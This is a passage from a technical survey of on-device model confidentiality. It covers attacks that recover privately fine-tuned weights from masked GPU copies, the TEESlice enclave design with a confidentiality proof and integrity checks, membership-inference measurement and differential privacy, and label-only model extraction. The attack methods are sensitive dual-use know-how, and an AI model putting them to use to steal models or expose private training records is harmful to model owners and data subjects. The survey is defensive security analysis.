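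If the baseline is the usual black-box one, a score below 1 mostly shows that the attack was weak, as with MirageNet's masks.

LoRO and ArrowCloak change their secret masks from time to time, so the GPU receives several masked versions of the same private weights. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, Collapse, to exploit this. They assume the attacker has recorded several versions under different keys, at least four of which can be lined up with each other, and has the public checkpoint and labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the training set. ArrowRevelio needs only one recording and no labelled data.

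The first step matches columns between two recordings by counting dimensions, without using the checkpoint. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each recording. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, all 64 exposed columns are combinations of those private columns and four mask vectors, two from each recording, so they span only 36 dimensions. If the sets share 31 private columns, they span 37. If they share none, they span all 64. The attacker can therefore find out how many private columns two sets share, and by swapping columns in and out can work out which column in one recording corresponds to which in the other.

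The same reasoning exposes the masks. Two sets of different private columns from the same pair of recordings normally share only the mask vectors, so the four dimensions that both sets span are the masked ones. The other 764 dimensions are clean. A second pair of recordings has different masks, so a different 764 dimensions are clean. Together, the clean dimensions from the two pairs cover the whole space.

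Changing the mask therefore gives the attacker the information that a single recording lacks. Collapse can recover the masked dimensions, which ArrowRevelio has to fill in from the public checkpoint. This also weakens the case for using more secret vectors, because the dimension-counting argument for columns of 768 entries should hold in theory up to about rank 128. Rounding errors could make it fail at lower ranks, and Zhou and colleagues do not report testing it at such ranks.

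After removing the low-rank mask, the attacker matches the columns to the checkpoint by direction, as in ArrowMatch. A sparse mask hardly affects the matching, because changing a few of a column's 768 entries barely changes its direction. The attacker then resets the entries that look most out of place to their public values and trains the model on the labelled examples.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. The black-box baseline was 62.5% and the white-box baseline was 91.1%.

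| Mask | Surrogate trained directly from the disguised weights | Surrogate built by Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four mask operations combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |

Collapse defeats every mask, although all of them pass the designers' earlier test. In three further runs on BERT against the combined mask, Zhou and colleagues compared the output of each step of the attack with the true secrets. The attack had aligned all the columns and recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly before any training began, so the labelled data cannot explain the result.

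Each accuracy comes from a single run, and Zhou and colleagues attacked each scheme's weight transformation instead of the complete published system. The black-box baseline also looks low. One of its models scored 51% on the film-review task, barely better than guessing, so a more careful black-box attacker might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with the white-box baseline is stronger evidence, because the surrogates came within about one percentage point of it.

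The need for several recordings is a small obstacle in practice, because a customer who owns the device can record for as long as the product is in use. ArrowCloak remains vulnerable even if the model owner stops changing the keys, because ArrowRevelio works on one recording. It is less clear whether one recording would be enough for LoRO. TransLinkGuard and TSQP have no low-rank mask to remove, so the attack on them is close to plain ArrowMatch.

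### The defence proposed with Collapse

Zhou and colleagues propose their own defence, O_ext, which adds column and row mixing to the older masks. Under the Collapse attack, which was not adapted to O_ext, surrogate accuracy averaged 62.2% over nine combinations of model and task, or 1.00 times the black-box baseline. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that O_ext is universally secure.

Individual results vary widely around the average. The surrogate reached 0.78 times the baseline for an image classifier and 1.31 times (67% against 51%) for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on film reviews. Counting every result below the baseline as 1.00, because an attacker can always fall back on the black-box approach, raises the average to about 1.06. The excess may be noise, particularly with such a weak baseline, but the experiment doesn't rule out that O_ext leaks information even to an attack designed for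 something else.

An adaptive attack would start from the mixing. If O_ext mixed only columns, each exposed column would be close to a combination of two public ones, and an attacker would have only 294,528 pairs to try in a layer with 768 columns. Mixing the rows as well blocks this simple search. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks on the mixing to future work, so there is little evidence about how hard they would be.

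### What the sequence supports

These results contradict two premises in the argument from failed attacks. The attacks the designers listed were not the strongest available, and later attackers did much better. ArrowCloak lasted about a year and LoRO about nine months. Wang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues knew the subject well and had each just broken other people's schemes, so carelessness does not explain the failures. They were checking that they had fixed a particular fault, but a fix can introduce a new one. ArrowCloak's shared vector, for instance, exists only because its designers wanted to hide directions with little overhead.

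These four papers are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the later attacks on ArrowCloak both end by comparing directions with the public checkpoint, as ArrowMatch does. If owners did not start from public checkpoints, that step would fail in all of these attacks.

Published breaks are also a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks and choose targets they expect to break. Nobody can therefore estimate the share of weak masks by counting published breaks. This bias does not cast doubt on the individual breaks, because other people can rerun a working attack. Liu and colleagues used ArrowCloak's released settings, which makes it hard to argue that they attacked a weakened copy.

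Wang and colleagues' choice of targets also gives some protection against selection bias. They listed eight earlier schemes, attacked five, and skipped two that use the same shuffle as TransLinkGuard. They excluded only GroupCover, arguing that it makes the enclave do too much work. That is a fair reason, but *Game of Arrows* and the GroupCover paper share four authors, so an independent test would be welcome. Zhou and colleagues did not attack GroupCover either.

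The algebra gives the stronger argument against the family, because any scheme built from the four operations, including future ones, will preserve the features that those operations leave unchanged. An attacker with the checkpoint can use these features as long as the masks are light. Collapse's success against all four operations together supports the same conclusion. An owner who ships a fine-tuned model should assume that these masks will not protect it.

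The case does not extend to every mask that takes little compute. The argument about directions does not apply as it stands to GroupCover and O_ext, because they mix columns. The case also does not cover Braverman and Newman's masks, which use modular arithmetic and a much higher rank. Modular arithmetic removes the lengths and angles that ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio use, but a low-rank mask without added noise would still be open to the first steps of Collapse, because counting dimensions works just as well modulo a prime.

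Membership inference also remains largely untested, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured it. However, any trace of the private training records lies in the changes that fine-tuning made to the checkpoint, and ArrowRevelio recovers most of those changes. An attacker with the rebuilt model could probably identify training records about as well as someone with the original weights.

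## Keeping every private weight inside the enclave

The attacks on masked weights recover what private training added to a public checkpoint. An owner can avoid these attacks by never putting those additions on the GPU, even masked. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a design, TEESlice, in 2023, and Li and colleagues extended it to transformers in 2024. In this design, the GPU holds only weights that anyone can download. If the enclave also pads the activations, it becomes possible to prove confidentiality for the whole system.

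### Training after the split

When an owner fine-tunes the whole network before choosing which parts to protect, traces of the private records can end up in any layer, because each training step adjusts nearly every weight. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier designs had to do, on average, 82 to 95% of the computation inside the enclave to bring extraction down to the black-box baseline. The share varied so much between networks and datasets that an owner could not predict it.

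TEESlice reverses the order:

1. The owner takes a public model as the backbone and freezes its weights.
2. The owner adds many small private layers, called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a layer shortly after it. It is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it runs alongside.
3. The owner trains the slices on the private data, together with an importance score that multiplies each slice's output.
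4. The owner removes the slices with the lowest scores and retrains the rest, repeating this while accuracy stays within 1% of a conventionally fine-tuned model's.

On the customer's device, the enclave runs the slices and the non-linear layers. The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers on padded activations.

The slices have to be spread through the network to keep it accurate. A simpler design from 2020, eNNclave, used unmodified public layers for most of the network and kept private weights only at the end. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by an average of 34%.

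### A proof for the whole system

We assume for now that the GPU computes as instructed, the enclave uses a fresh pad every time, and the attacker already knows where the slices are. The simulation test is whether an outsider without the slices' weights could fake everything visible on the GPU.

1. The offloaded weights come from the public checkpoint, so the outsider can copy them.
2. At the first linear layer, the GPU receives h₁ + r₁ mod p. The pad r₁ is uniform and independent of the activations h₁, so the message is uniformly random whatever h₁ is.
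3. At the second layer, h₂ depends on the input, the slices and everything computed so far. The enclave draws r₂ independently of all of these, so h₂ + r₂ is also uniformly random and has no connection with the first message.
4. The same holds for every later layer and every later input, including inputs the attacker chooses after seeing earlier answers.
5. The GPU calculates its results from the messages and the public weights, so the outsider can calculate them too.
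6. The enclave removes the pads exactly, so the answers are the same as if the whole model ran inside the enclave.

The simulator therefore copies the checkpoint, generates a random list of the right length for each layer, and does the GPU's arithmetic on those lists. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the real view for every possible set of slice weights. An attacker who records the real view, whatever their goal, therefore learns nothing beyond what the model's answers reveal.

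The secrecy is perfect if the pads are truly random, but only computational if the enclave uses AES to generate the pads or to encrypt the stored corrections.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues state this as a theorem in the body of their papers. They argue informally that the enclave holds everything that is private and encrypts what it sends out, then test the design with the attacks they used on earlier schemes. The missing proof is short, but writing it out shows which conditions the design must meet.

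One condition is that the enclave never reuses a pad. Reuse exposes combinations of the activations, as Saini and colleagues showed for masks built from a fixed set of vectors. The weights that TEESlice offloads are already public, but an attacker who learned enough about the activations on both sides of a slice could start solving for the slice's private weights.

### Keeping the backbone public

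The first step of the proof fails if private training changes the backbone at all, and freezing the weights may not prevent this. ResNet18, the image classifier that Zhang and colleagues used as their backbone, contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages collected during training. Common training software keeps updating these averages after the developer has frozen the weights. Developers often merge the averages into the neighbouring convolution to save time. Doing this after private training puts statistics about the private data on the GPU.

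An owner can check this condition by rounding the offloaded weights and the weights in the public file to integers in the same way, then comparing them. The two sets should match exactly.

The version for transformers uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices beside it. These thin matrices become the slices. Pads save no work in ordinary attention, so Li and colleagues replace some attention modules with a "linear" kind that multiplies activations only by weights. The enclave can offload these multiplications with pads.

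The new modules have weights too, and the paper does not explain what data they are trained on. If the owner trains the modules on the private data along with the slices and then offloads the modules, the GPU holds private weights unencrypted. The pads would still hide the activations, but the proof would no longer cover the model. The owner could avoid this by training the modules on public data and freezing them before training the slices on private data.

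### What the slice positions reveal

Pruning uses the private data to decide which slices to keep. If there are k candidate positions, the final pattern is one of 2^k, so it reveals at most k bits about that data. The vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested had two candidates in each block, so k was 24 for the smaller models and 48 for the larger ones.

The messages to the GPU do not reveal the pattern, because the GPU runs the same backbone layers either way. An attacker might still infer the pattern from pauses while the enclave runs a slice, or from the size of the encrypted file containing the slices.

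Knowing the pattern can multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 2^k, since an attacker without it could guess it correctly with probability at least 2^-k. This bound is strong against extraction, because the 24 slices in the smaller transformers contain about 147,000 weights before pruning, and 24 bits can describe only a tiny part of them. The bound is useless against membership inference, where the secret is a single bit. One person's record could, in principle, change whether the model passes the accuracy threshold, and so whether another slice is removed. An attacker would probably find this very hard to exploit, but the bound does not rule it out.

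Li and colleagues write that the pruning settings affect only the enclave's workload, not privacy. This is true of the slices' weights but not strictly of their positions. To make it true of the positions too, an owner can choose them using public data, or keep every candidate and accept the extra computation. Otherwise, the theorem's statement of what the scheme leaks has to include the positions.

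### Catching a GPU that returns false results

If the customer makes the GPU add an error e to its result, the enclave still subtracts the correction g(r) and gets g(h) + e instead of g(h). The customer can therefore change an activation by any chosen amount without knowing the activation's original value.

Fresh pads keep the next message uniformly random even then, but the model's final answer may change. Li and colleagues describe attackers who make small changes of this kind and watch the effects to work out what is hidden in the enclave. The customer could, for example, increase one input of a slice until the predicted label flips. Ordinary queries do not let a customer change values inside the network, so the black-box baseline no longer applies.

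TEESlice uses a test published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977. Let x be the padded activations, W the public weight matrix, and y the result that the GPU claims is xW. Before the model runs, the enclave picks a secret list s of random numbers modulo the prime p and computes Ws. It then checks whether

y·s = x·(Ws) mod p

If the result is correct, the two sides are equal, because both are the product of x, W and s. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing xW takes 16.8 million.

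For example, let p = 257, let x be (210, 97), and let W have the columns (3, 5) and (1, 2). The correct result is (87, 147). If s is (10, 20), then Ws is (50, 90), and both sides of the check equal 212. If the GPU returns (88, 147), the left side becomes 222 and the enclave detects the error.

Some false results pass the check. For example, the GPU could add (2, −1), which changes the left side by 2 × 10 − 1 × 20 = 0. In general, an error e passes only if e·s = 0 mod p. For any nonzero entry of e, whatever the other entries of s are, exactly one of the p possible values for the matching entry of s makes the sum zero. If the GPU does not know s, any error it chooses therefore goes undetected with probability 1/p.

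With *Slalom*'s modulus, 2^24 − 3, this probability is about 1 in 17 million. A second independent list reduces it to about 1 in 280 trillion. Unlike the hidden test inputs in Soter and TSQP, s never leaves the enclave.

Two details in the published description would weaken the check:

- **The modulus.** Zhang and colleagues require only that p be greater than 2^8. With p = 257, one false result in 257 would pass. The modulus would also be too small to hold a layer's output. Their prototype reuses code from *Slalom*, so its modulus was probably much larger.
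- **The timing.** They suggest running the check "periodically". If the enclave checks one result in ten, a single false result escapes nine times out of ten.

For the proof to cover a dishonest GPU, the enclave has to check every GPU result before it releases an answer that depends on it, and stop at the first failure. The simulator can then stop whenever the GPU returns a false result, and its output differs from that of the real execution with probability at most about q/p after q false results.

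### Results from 2023 and 2024

The two studies used image classifiers and ran the same attacks as on earlier designs. The attacker knew the backbone and the positions of the slices.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of network and dataset | 12 | 20 |
| Extraction accuracy, relative to the black-box baseline | 1.24 times | 1.32 times |
| Share of computation in the enclave | 4.95% | 3.44% |
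| Average speed-up over running the whole model in SGX | 18 times | 23 times |

On three language tasks with BART, an older language model, surrogates averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 56.1%. They averaged 81.5% when the whole model was exposed.

The speed-ups depend heavily on which network TEESlice replaced. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the backbone throughout, so their "protected VGG16" is a ResNet18 with slices, and its speed-up is measured against the original, much slower network inside SGX. Where the original was also a ResNet18, throughput rose from 7.7 images per second to between 47 and 65, or about 6 to 8.5 times, compared with 289 images per second on an unprotected GPU.

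The GPU contributed little to the speedup. When Li and colleagues ran the backbone on the ordinary processor outside the enclave, they still got 38 to 49 images per second. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the backbone out of SGX's restricted memory. With the GPU, data transfer took 36% of the time and the GPU's arithmetic only 3%. These figures exclude pad preparation.

The average relative accuracy loss was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, an old network that gained accuracy from the better backbone. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8% for ResNet18 and from 81.0% to 76.5% for ResNet34. Both losses exceed the 1% that the pruning rule was supposed to allow. Both papers report no statistically significant difference, but there were too few comparisons to rule one out.

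For the vision transformers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point and the slices accounted for about 0.09% of the computation. That figure excludes the attention and non-linear steps that may also have to stay in the enclave. Li and colleagues report no attacks on these models.

### Why the score exceeded the baseline

If the GPU's view adds nothing, extraction would score 1.00 times the baseline on average, provided the same attacker attacked the same model with and without the view. The experiment did not make that comparison, so its score could differ from 1.00 even if the view adds nothing.

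The baseline attacker copied a conventionally fine-tuned network, starting from its public version. The attacker on TEESlice copied a different model, a ResNet18 with slices, and started from a different surrogate. Either difference can change the result even if TEESlice leaks nothing. A model built on a frozen public backbone may also be easier to imitate from its outputs, because the attacker can start from the same backbone.

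Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which backbone TEESlice used but not where the slices were. Their published figures, averaged in the same way, come to 1.40 times the baseline for this attacker, compared with 1.24 for the attacker who knew the positions. Neither attacker used the padded messages, so the excess comes from the choice of models and from chance, and is no reason to doubt the proof.

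Chance matters because the surrogates were poor. The individual ratios ranged from 0.71 to 2.11, and the largest came from comparing 30.9% accuracy with 14.6% on a ten-category task, where guessing gives 10%. Averaging ratios also pushes the result upwards. If one attack scores twice the baseline and another scores half, the average ratio is 1.25.

A better control would be to run the same TEESlice model entirely inside the enclave and let the same attacker query it. The proof implies that the results would be the same as for the split version. It does not show that a model with slices is as hard to copy from its answers as the network it replaced.

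The membership inference results are less informative than they look. The attack scored exactly 50.00% against TEESlice in all 20 combinations. Half of the records were in the training data, so a classifier that gives every record the same answer would also score exactly 50%. A working attack's scores would have varied at least a little by chance. The attack probably failed to function, and the proof is much better evidence that the data visible to the GPU does not help an attacker.

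### Limits and later work

TEESlice needs a public model that can already do most of the task. The tests used everyday photographs and faces, for which good public models exist. A task further from the public model's training data, such as an unusual kind of medical scan, might need so many slices that the enclave becomes slow again. Even in the published tests, the enclave used up to 64 MB of memory, which fits in SGX but would fill the protected memory of many phones.

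The design does not help a company that trains a model from scratch, because all of that model's weights are private and the enclave would have to hold them all. An owner also cannot apply TEESlice to a finished model without training again. *Amulet* (2025), which proposes a different kind of protected inference, criticises split designs of this type for needing a special architecture and additional training.

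ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse recover private weights from disguised copies. They can recover nothing from TEESlice's GPU, because the backbone it holds contains no private weights. An attack would have to exploit a failure of one of the proof's conditions, such as reused pads, or target the enclave or use the model's answers. Two 2026 surveys still present the design favourably. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* says its protection equals the black-box level, which matches the proof only if the baseline is the same model with slices. *SoK* is more cautious about enclave defences in general, noting that mobile developers still have no widely adopted software for deploying them.

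Newer systems use the same division between public and private weights in other settings. In *Gecko* (2026), the user runs a frozen public encoder on their own device, encrypts the features and sends them to a server. The server runs the private part of the model with homomorphic encryption, so the private weights never reach the user's device. As in TEESlice, the public part contains nothing trained for the task. *Gecko* sets out ideal conditions for dividing the model and separately tests whether the public parts help an attacker.

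*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) combines a public language model with private LoRA weights on a cloud server protected by TDX. The public model doesn't need to be secret, but it must match a version that both the client and the owner of the private weights have approved.

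## What the model's answers still reveal

The proof for TEESlice does not establish how much the model's answers reveal. Even with a perfect split, the customer can query the model, just as they could if it ran entirely inside the enclave.

Zhang et al. and Li et al. call a fully enclosed model that returns only labels the "upper bound" on the protection a split can offer, and say they do not aim to stop leakage through the labels. This ranks deployments correctly, but the black-box baseline measures only how well one attacker did. Their attacker used Knockoff Nets, a standard tool for training a surrogate on a model's answers. If such an attacker reaches 60% accuracy and someone publishes a method next year that reaches 75% with the same queries, every perfectly split model will be easier to copy than its owner thought, even though the proofs about the GPU would still be correct.

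Proving a limit on what the model's answers reveal takes a separate theorem for each attack. Owners can get one for membership inference by training the model in a particular way. For extraction, most known theorems show that the attack can succeed.

### A provable limit on membership inference

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to involve randomness, and not of a finished model. Let D be any dataset and D′ the same dataset with one more record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

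Pr(model from D′ is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model from D is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged.

An attacker who wants to know whether the extra record was in the data will answer "member" for some models and "non-member" for others. Let S contain the models for which he answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), the chance that he says "member" when the record was in the data. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance that he says so when it was not. The definition therefore gives

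TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This argument does not depend on the attacker's method, computing power or number of queries. It also covers an attacker who has the weights, so the limit would still hold if the enclave failed completely. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the limit holds for every choice of dataset and record, not just on average.

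The table gives the highest possible true-positive rate when δ is negligible.

| ε | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | 3.0% |

With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit, and exchanging D and D′ gives a limit of 99.97%. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore meaningfully restricts only attackers who almost never make a false accusation.

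If the insurer in the earlier hospital example initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's scan was in the training data, a "member" verdict can raise that to at most 2.7% when ε = 1 and at most 97% when ε = 8.

The δ allows for rare but complete failures. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/10,000, even though it would expose somebody every time. An owner therefore needs a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of records. The guarantee applies to individual records rather than people, so a patient with five scans in the data gets only ε = 5 protection from a procedure with ε = 1.

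The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the weights in a training step, then adds random noise, which reduces accuracy. In 2024 Aerni and colleagues wrote that on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, no current technique combined high accuracy with a privacy guarantee of even ε = 8. Getting above 91% accuracy required an ε of more than 100 million. Those figures are for training entirely on private data. Starting from a public model, as most owners of split models already do, gives a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. An owner of a TEESlice model would have to apply differential privacy to the pruning as well as to the slices' weights, because the positions of the slices also depend on the private records.

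### Why average accuracy misleads

Owners who train without differential privacy can only measure membership leakage by running attacks, and the result depends heavily on the measure. The main membership results for split deployments are average accuracies. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem with averages using two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. Both have the same average accuracy, even though Attack B is practically useless and Attack A completely exposes the people it identifies.

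A high average accuracy can also exaggerate the danger of an attack. One older attack labels a record a member of the training set when the model makes little error on it. It was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where it was most confident of membership. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which attackers seldom want to do.

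Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measures how many people an attacker can identify while making very few false accusations. Their own attack, LiRA, tests each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it.
2. He notes each model's confidence p in the record's correct label, converted to ln(p/(1 − p)) so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
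3. He fits one bell curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not.
4. He queries the private model and checks which curve better explains its confidence.

Suppose models trained with the record average 6 on this scale and models trained without it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the private model scores 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.6%, a model trained with the record is about 400 times more likely to produce that score than one trained without it. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks.

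If an app reports the model's confidence, hiding the weights may do little to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that attacks using only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as attacks using its weights, because the model's error on a record is the best single predictor of membership.

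Even the true-positive rate can mislead if the evaluation pools everyone's records. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "name and shame" program that reveals only whether one particular person was in the data. Adding enough people to the test can make the program look arbitrarily private, even though that person has no privacy. To see whether real models behave like this, they calculated the rates for each picture separately, using 20,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members across the whole dataset, but for the most exposed picture it detected its membership 99.9% of the time.

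The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a photo of a boat on land. In a hospital's data, the most exposed would probably be patients with rare conditions or scans filed under the wrong diagnosis.

Returning only a label does not necessarily protect such records. One exposed CIFAR-10 picture shows people but is labelled "truck". A model that memorised the picture will answer "truck", while a model that was not trained on it almost certainly won't, so an attacker who knows about the mistake may need only one query to tell whether the picture was in the training data. Aerni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers used labels alone to defeat defences that scrambled the confidence scores.

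Training 20,000 models takes too much computation for routine tests, so Aerni and colleagues propose adding a few hundred deliberately awkward records, called canaries, to the training data and attacking only those. With 500 mislabelled pictures and 64 models, they came close to the result for the most exposed picture. They then retested five heuristic defences using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, and found that the usual evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. A provable method can evidently also be a good heuristic, since a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD did better than all five defences with too little noise for its theorem to guarantee anything useful.

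All of these percentages come from small image classifiers, so they do not transfer to large language models. LiRA is hard to run against a language model's pre-training, because the attacker would have to train many comparable models from scratch. Private fine-tuning is probably an easier target, because an attacker who knows the public checkpoint only has to repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. The attacker still needs data similar to the owner's.

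### What an audit can prove

Privacy auditing uses the differential privacy inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves certain rates against a training procedure, the procedure's ε must satisfy

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Taken at face value, a true-positive rate of 99.9% with a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that ε is at least ln 999, or about 6.9. The pooled true-positive rate of 4% would give a lower bound of only ln 40, or about 3.7, so auditors get much stronger results by attacking the most exposed records. Audits can also catch software mistakes. If a developer claims ε = 1 and an audit shows that ε is at least 3, either the proof or the program is wrong.

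An audit that finds no leakage doesn't show that a procedure is private. If the attack's true- and false-positive rates are both 0.1%, the formula gives ε ≥ 0, which holds for every procedure, including one that another attack would break completely. Auditing can therefore give only a lower bound on leakage.

The number of training runs limits how large an ε even a perfect attack can demonstrate. The 3/n rule applies because the auditor repeats one fixed attack on independently trained models. If the attack produces no false positives in n runs without the record, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/n. The highest lower bound on ε that this can establish is about ln(n/3), or 5.8 for 1,000 runs. Demonstrating an ε of 8 on a single record would take about 9,000 runs without the record, plus additional runs with it.

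### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

Model extraction can mean obtaining a surrogate that behaves like the original on ordinary inputs, or obtaining the weights themselves, which give a copy that matches the original on every input. The benchmarks for split deployments measure the first kind.

Nobody can prevent an attacker with unlimited queries from copying a model's behaviour, since he could in principle record the answer to every input. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, states this as an impossibility theorem. It also derives a cap on the number of answers an owner can safely give on random inputs. Ignoring small terms, the cap is proportional to d/t², where d measures the model's complexity and t is the error rate of the best copy the owner will tolerate. Preventing even rough copies with a 10% error rate therefore requires a cap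 100 times lower than preventing copies with a 1% error rate.

Keeping the number of answers under the cap is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker who chooses his inputs can copy the model with far fewer. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that separates its inputs with one flat boundary. The attacker can use each answer to narrow down where the boundary is, so the number of queries grows only with d × log(1/t), where d is the number of input features and t is the copy's error rate. For a 1% error and ignoring constants, that is about 7d queries instead of 10,000d.

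The same paper considers owners who randomise some answers, and proves that this increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor. Suppose an enclave gives the wrong one of two labels at random 20% of the time, to honest customers as well as attackers. An attacker can repeat each question and take the majority answer. By a standard bound, 77 repetitions of each question are enough to get all of 10,000 questions right with 99% probability, and 103 are enough for a million questions.

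### Recovering weights from labels

Exact recovery is possible for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs because their output changes linearly until some ReLU switches on or off, and then the slope changes. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6). Where it switches, the output's slope changes by some multiple of 2 in the x₁ direction and by the same multiple of 3 in the x₂ direction. The attacker learns the ratio of the two weights from these changes and the constant from the position of the switch. He cannot learn the overall scale, but he doesn't need it, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. After recovering one layer, he can work on the next.

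If the app returns only labels, the attacker cannot see slopes, but he can still find the boundary between two labels by changing an input until the label changes. The boundary consists of flat pieces and it bends wherever a ReLU switches, so the bends reveal the same ratios.

The first attack of this type, published in 2024, took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks are almost always on. These neurons cause hardly any bends, and in deeper layers the number of queries needed to see one switch can grow exponentially. Ito and colleagues showed how to infer such a neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy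 may have different weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

In September 2026 the same group demonstrated what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several hidden layers (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the figure does not directly show how well the copies recognise real pictures.

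The main advance was in finding which side of each switching point is "on". The older method had to follow the boundary away from each bend, which takes many more queries. The new method compares the angles of the flat pieces the attacker has already measured. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new method got 506 of 510 neurons right, compared with 337 for the older one. That test gave both methods exact measurements, which a real attacker would not have.

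Two other papers remove practical obstacles to extraction. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by neuron and reports extraction several orders of magnitude faster, in tests that included LeNet-5, a small early image classifier. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, drop the assumption that the attacker already knows the architecture of a convolutional network. A neuron whose window covers 3 by 3 points has non-zero weights for only those nine points, so the recovered weights reveal the size of the window and how far it moves at each step. Their attack recovered the exact architecture of every model they tested.

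The networks attacked so far are much smaller than the ones people put in split deployments. Those with 16 neurons per layer have roughly 14,000 weights, whereas ResNet18 has about 11 million. The attacks also need many queries: Ito and colleagues used 400,000 measured bends for each six-layer network, and each bend takes multiple queries. The usual limit of 1% of the training data would allow about 600 queries for a dataset of 60,000 digits, but that limit is an assumption. The TEESlice prototype classifies about 50 pictures a second, so a customer could make over four million queries a day unless the enclave counts queries and stops answering at a limit.

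The label-only attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any input and that the network uses high-precision arithmetic. A split model that rounds its values to integers to use one-time pads violates the second assumption, so the published methods may fail on it, but this does not prove that the model is safe.

### Defences that watch for suspicious queries

Some owners monitor customers' queries to try to detect extraction. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that for some models, no efficient monitor can learn anything useful from the queries.

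The method disguises each question by combining it with earlier ones. Suppose the private model takes a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of 1s fall in certain secret positions, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the answer for 1000 without asking about that string. He has already asked about two random strings, 1100 and 0110, and got 1 for both. He adds all three strings bit by bit, modulo 2, and asks about the result, 0010. The model outputs 1. Adding the three answers modulo 2 gives 1, which is the answer for 1000.

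In the full method, the attacker also flips a few bits at random, so telling the disguised queries from random strings would require solving Learning Parity with Noise, the problem behind Braverman and Newman's masks. Canetti and Karchmer prove that if this problem is hard, a monitor who sees every query and answer learns no more than it would from random examples. The theorem covers noisy versions of this bit-counting model and decision trees of moderate size.

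A designer therefore cannot prove that a monitor catches every efficient thief, whatever the model, while letting through customers who send random inputs. However, the theorem does not cover neural networks, and real customers do not send random inputs. An inspection camera could refuse any input that doesn't look like a circuit board, which would also obstruct the attacks that search for bends. This defence would be heuristic, and it would have to run inside the enclave because the customer controls the rest of the device.

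### Why differential privacy does not prevent extraction

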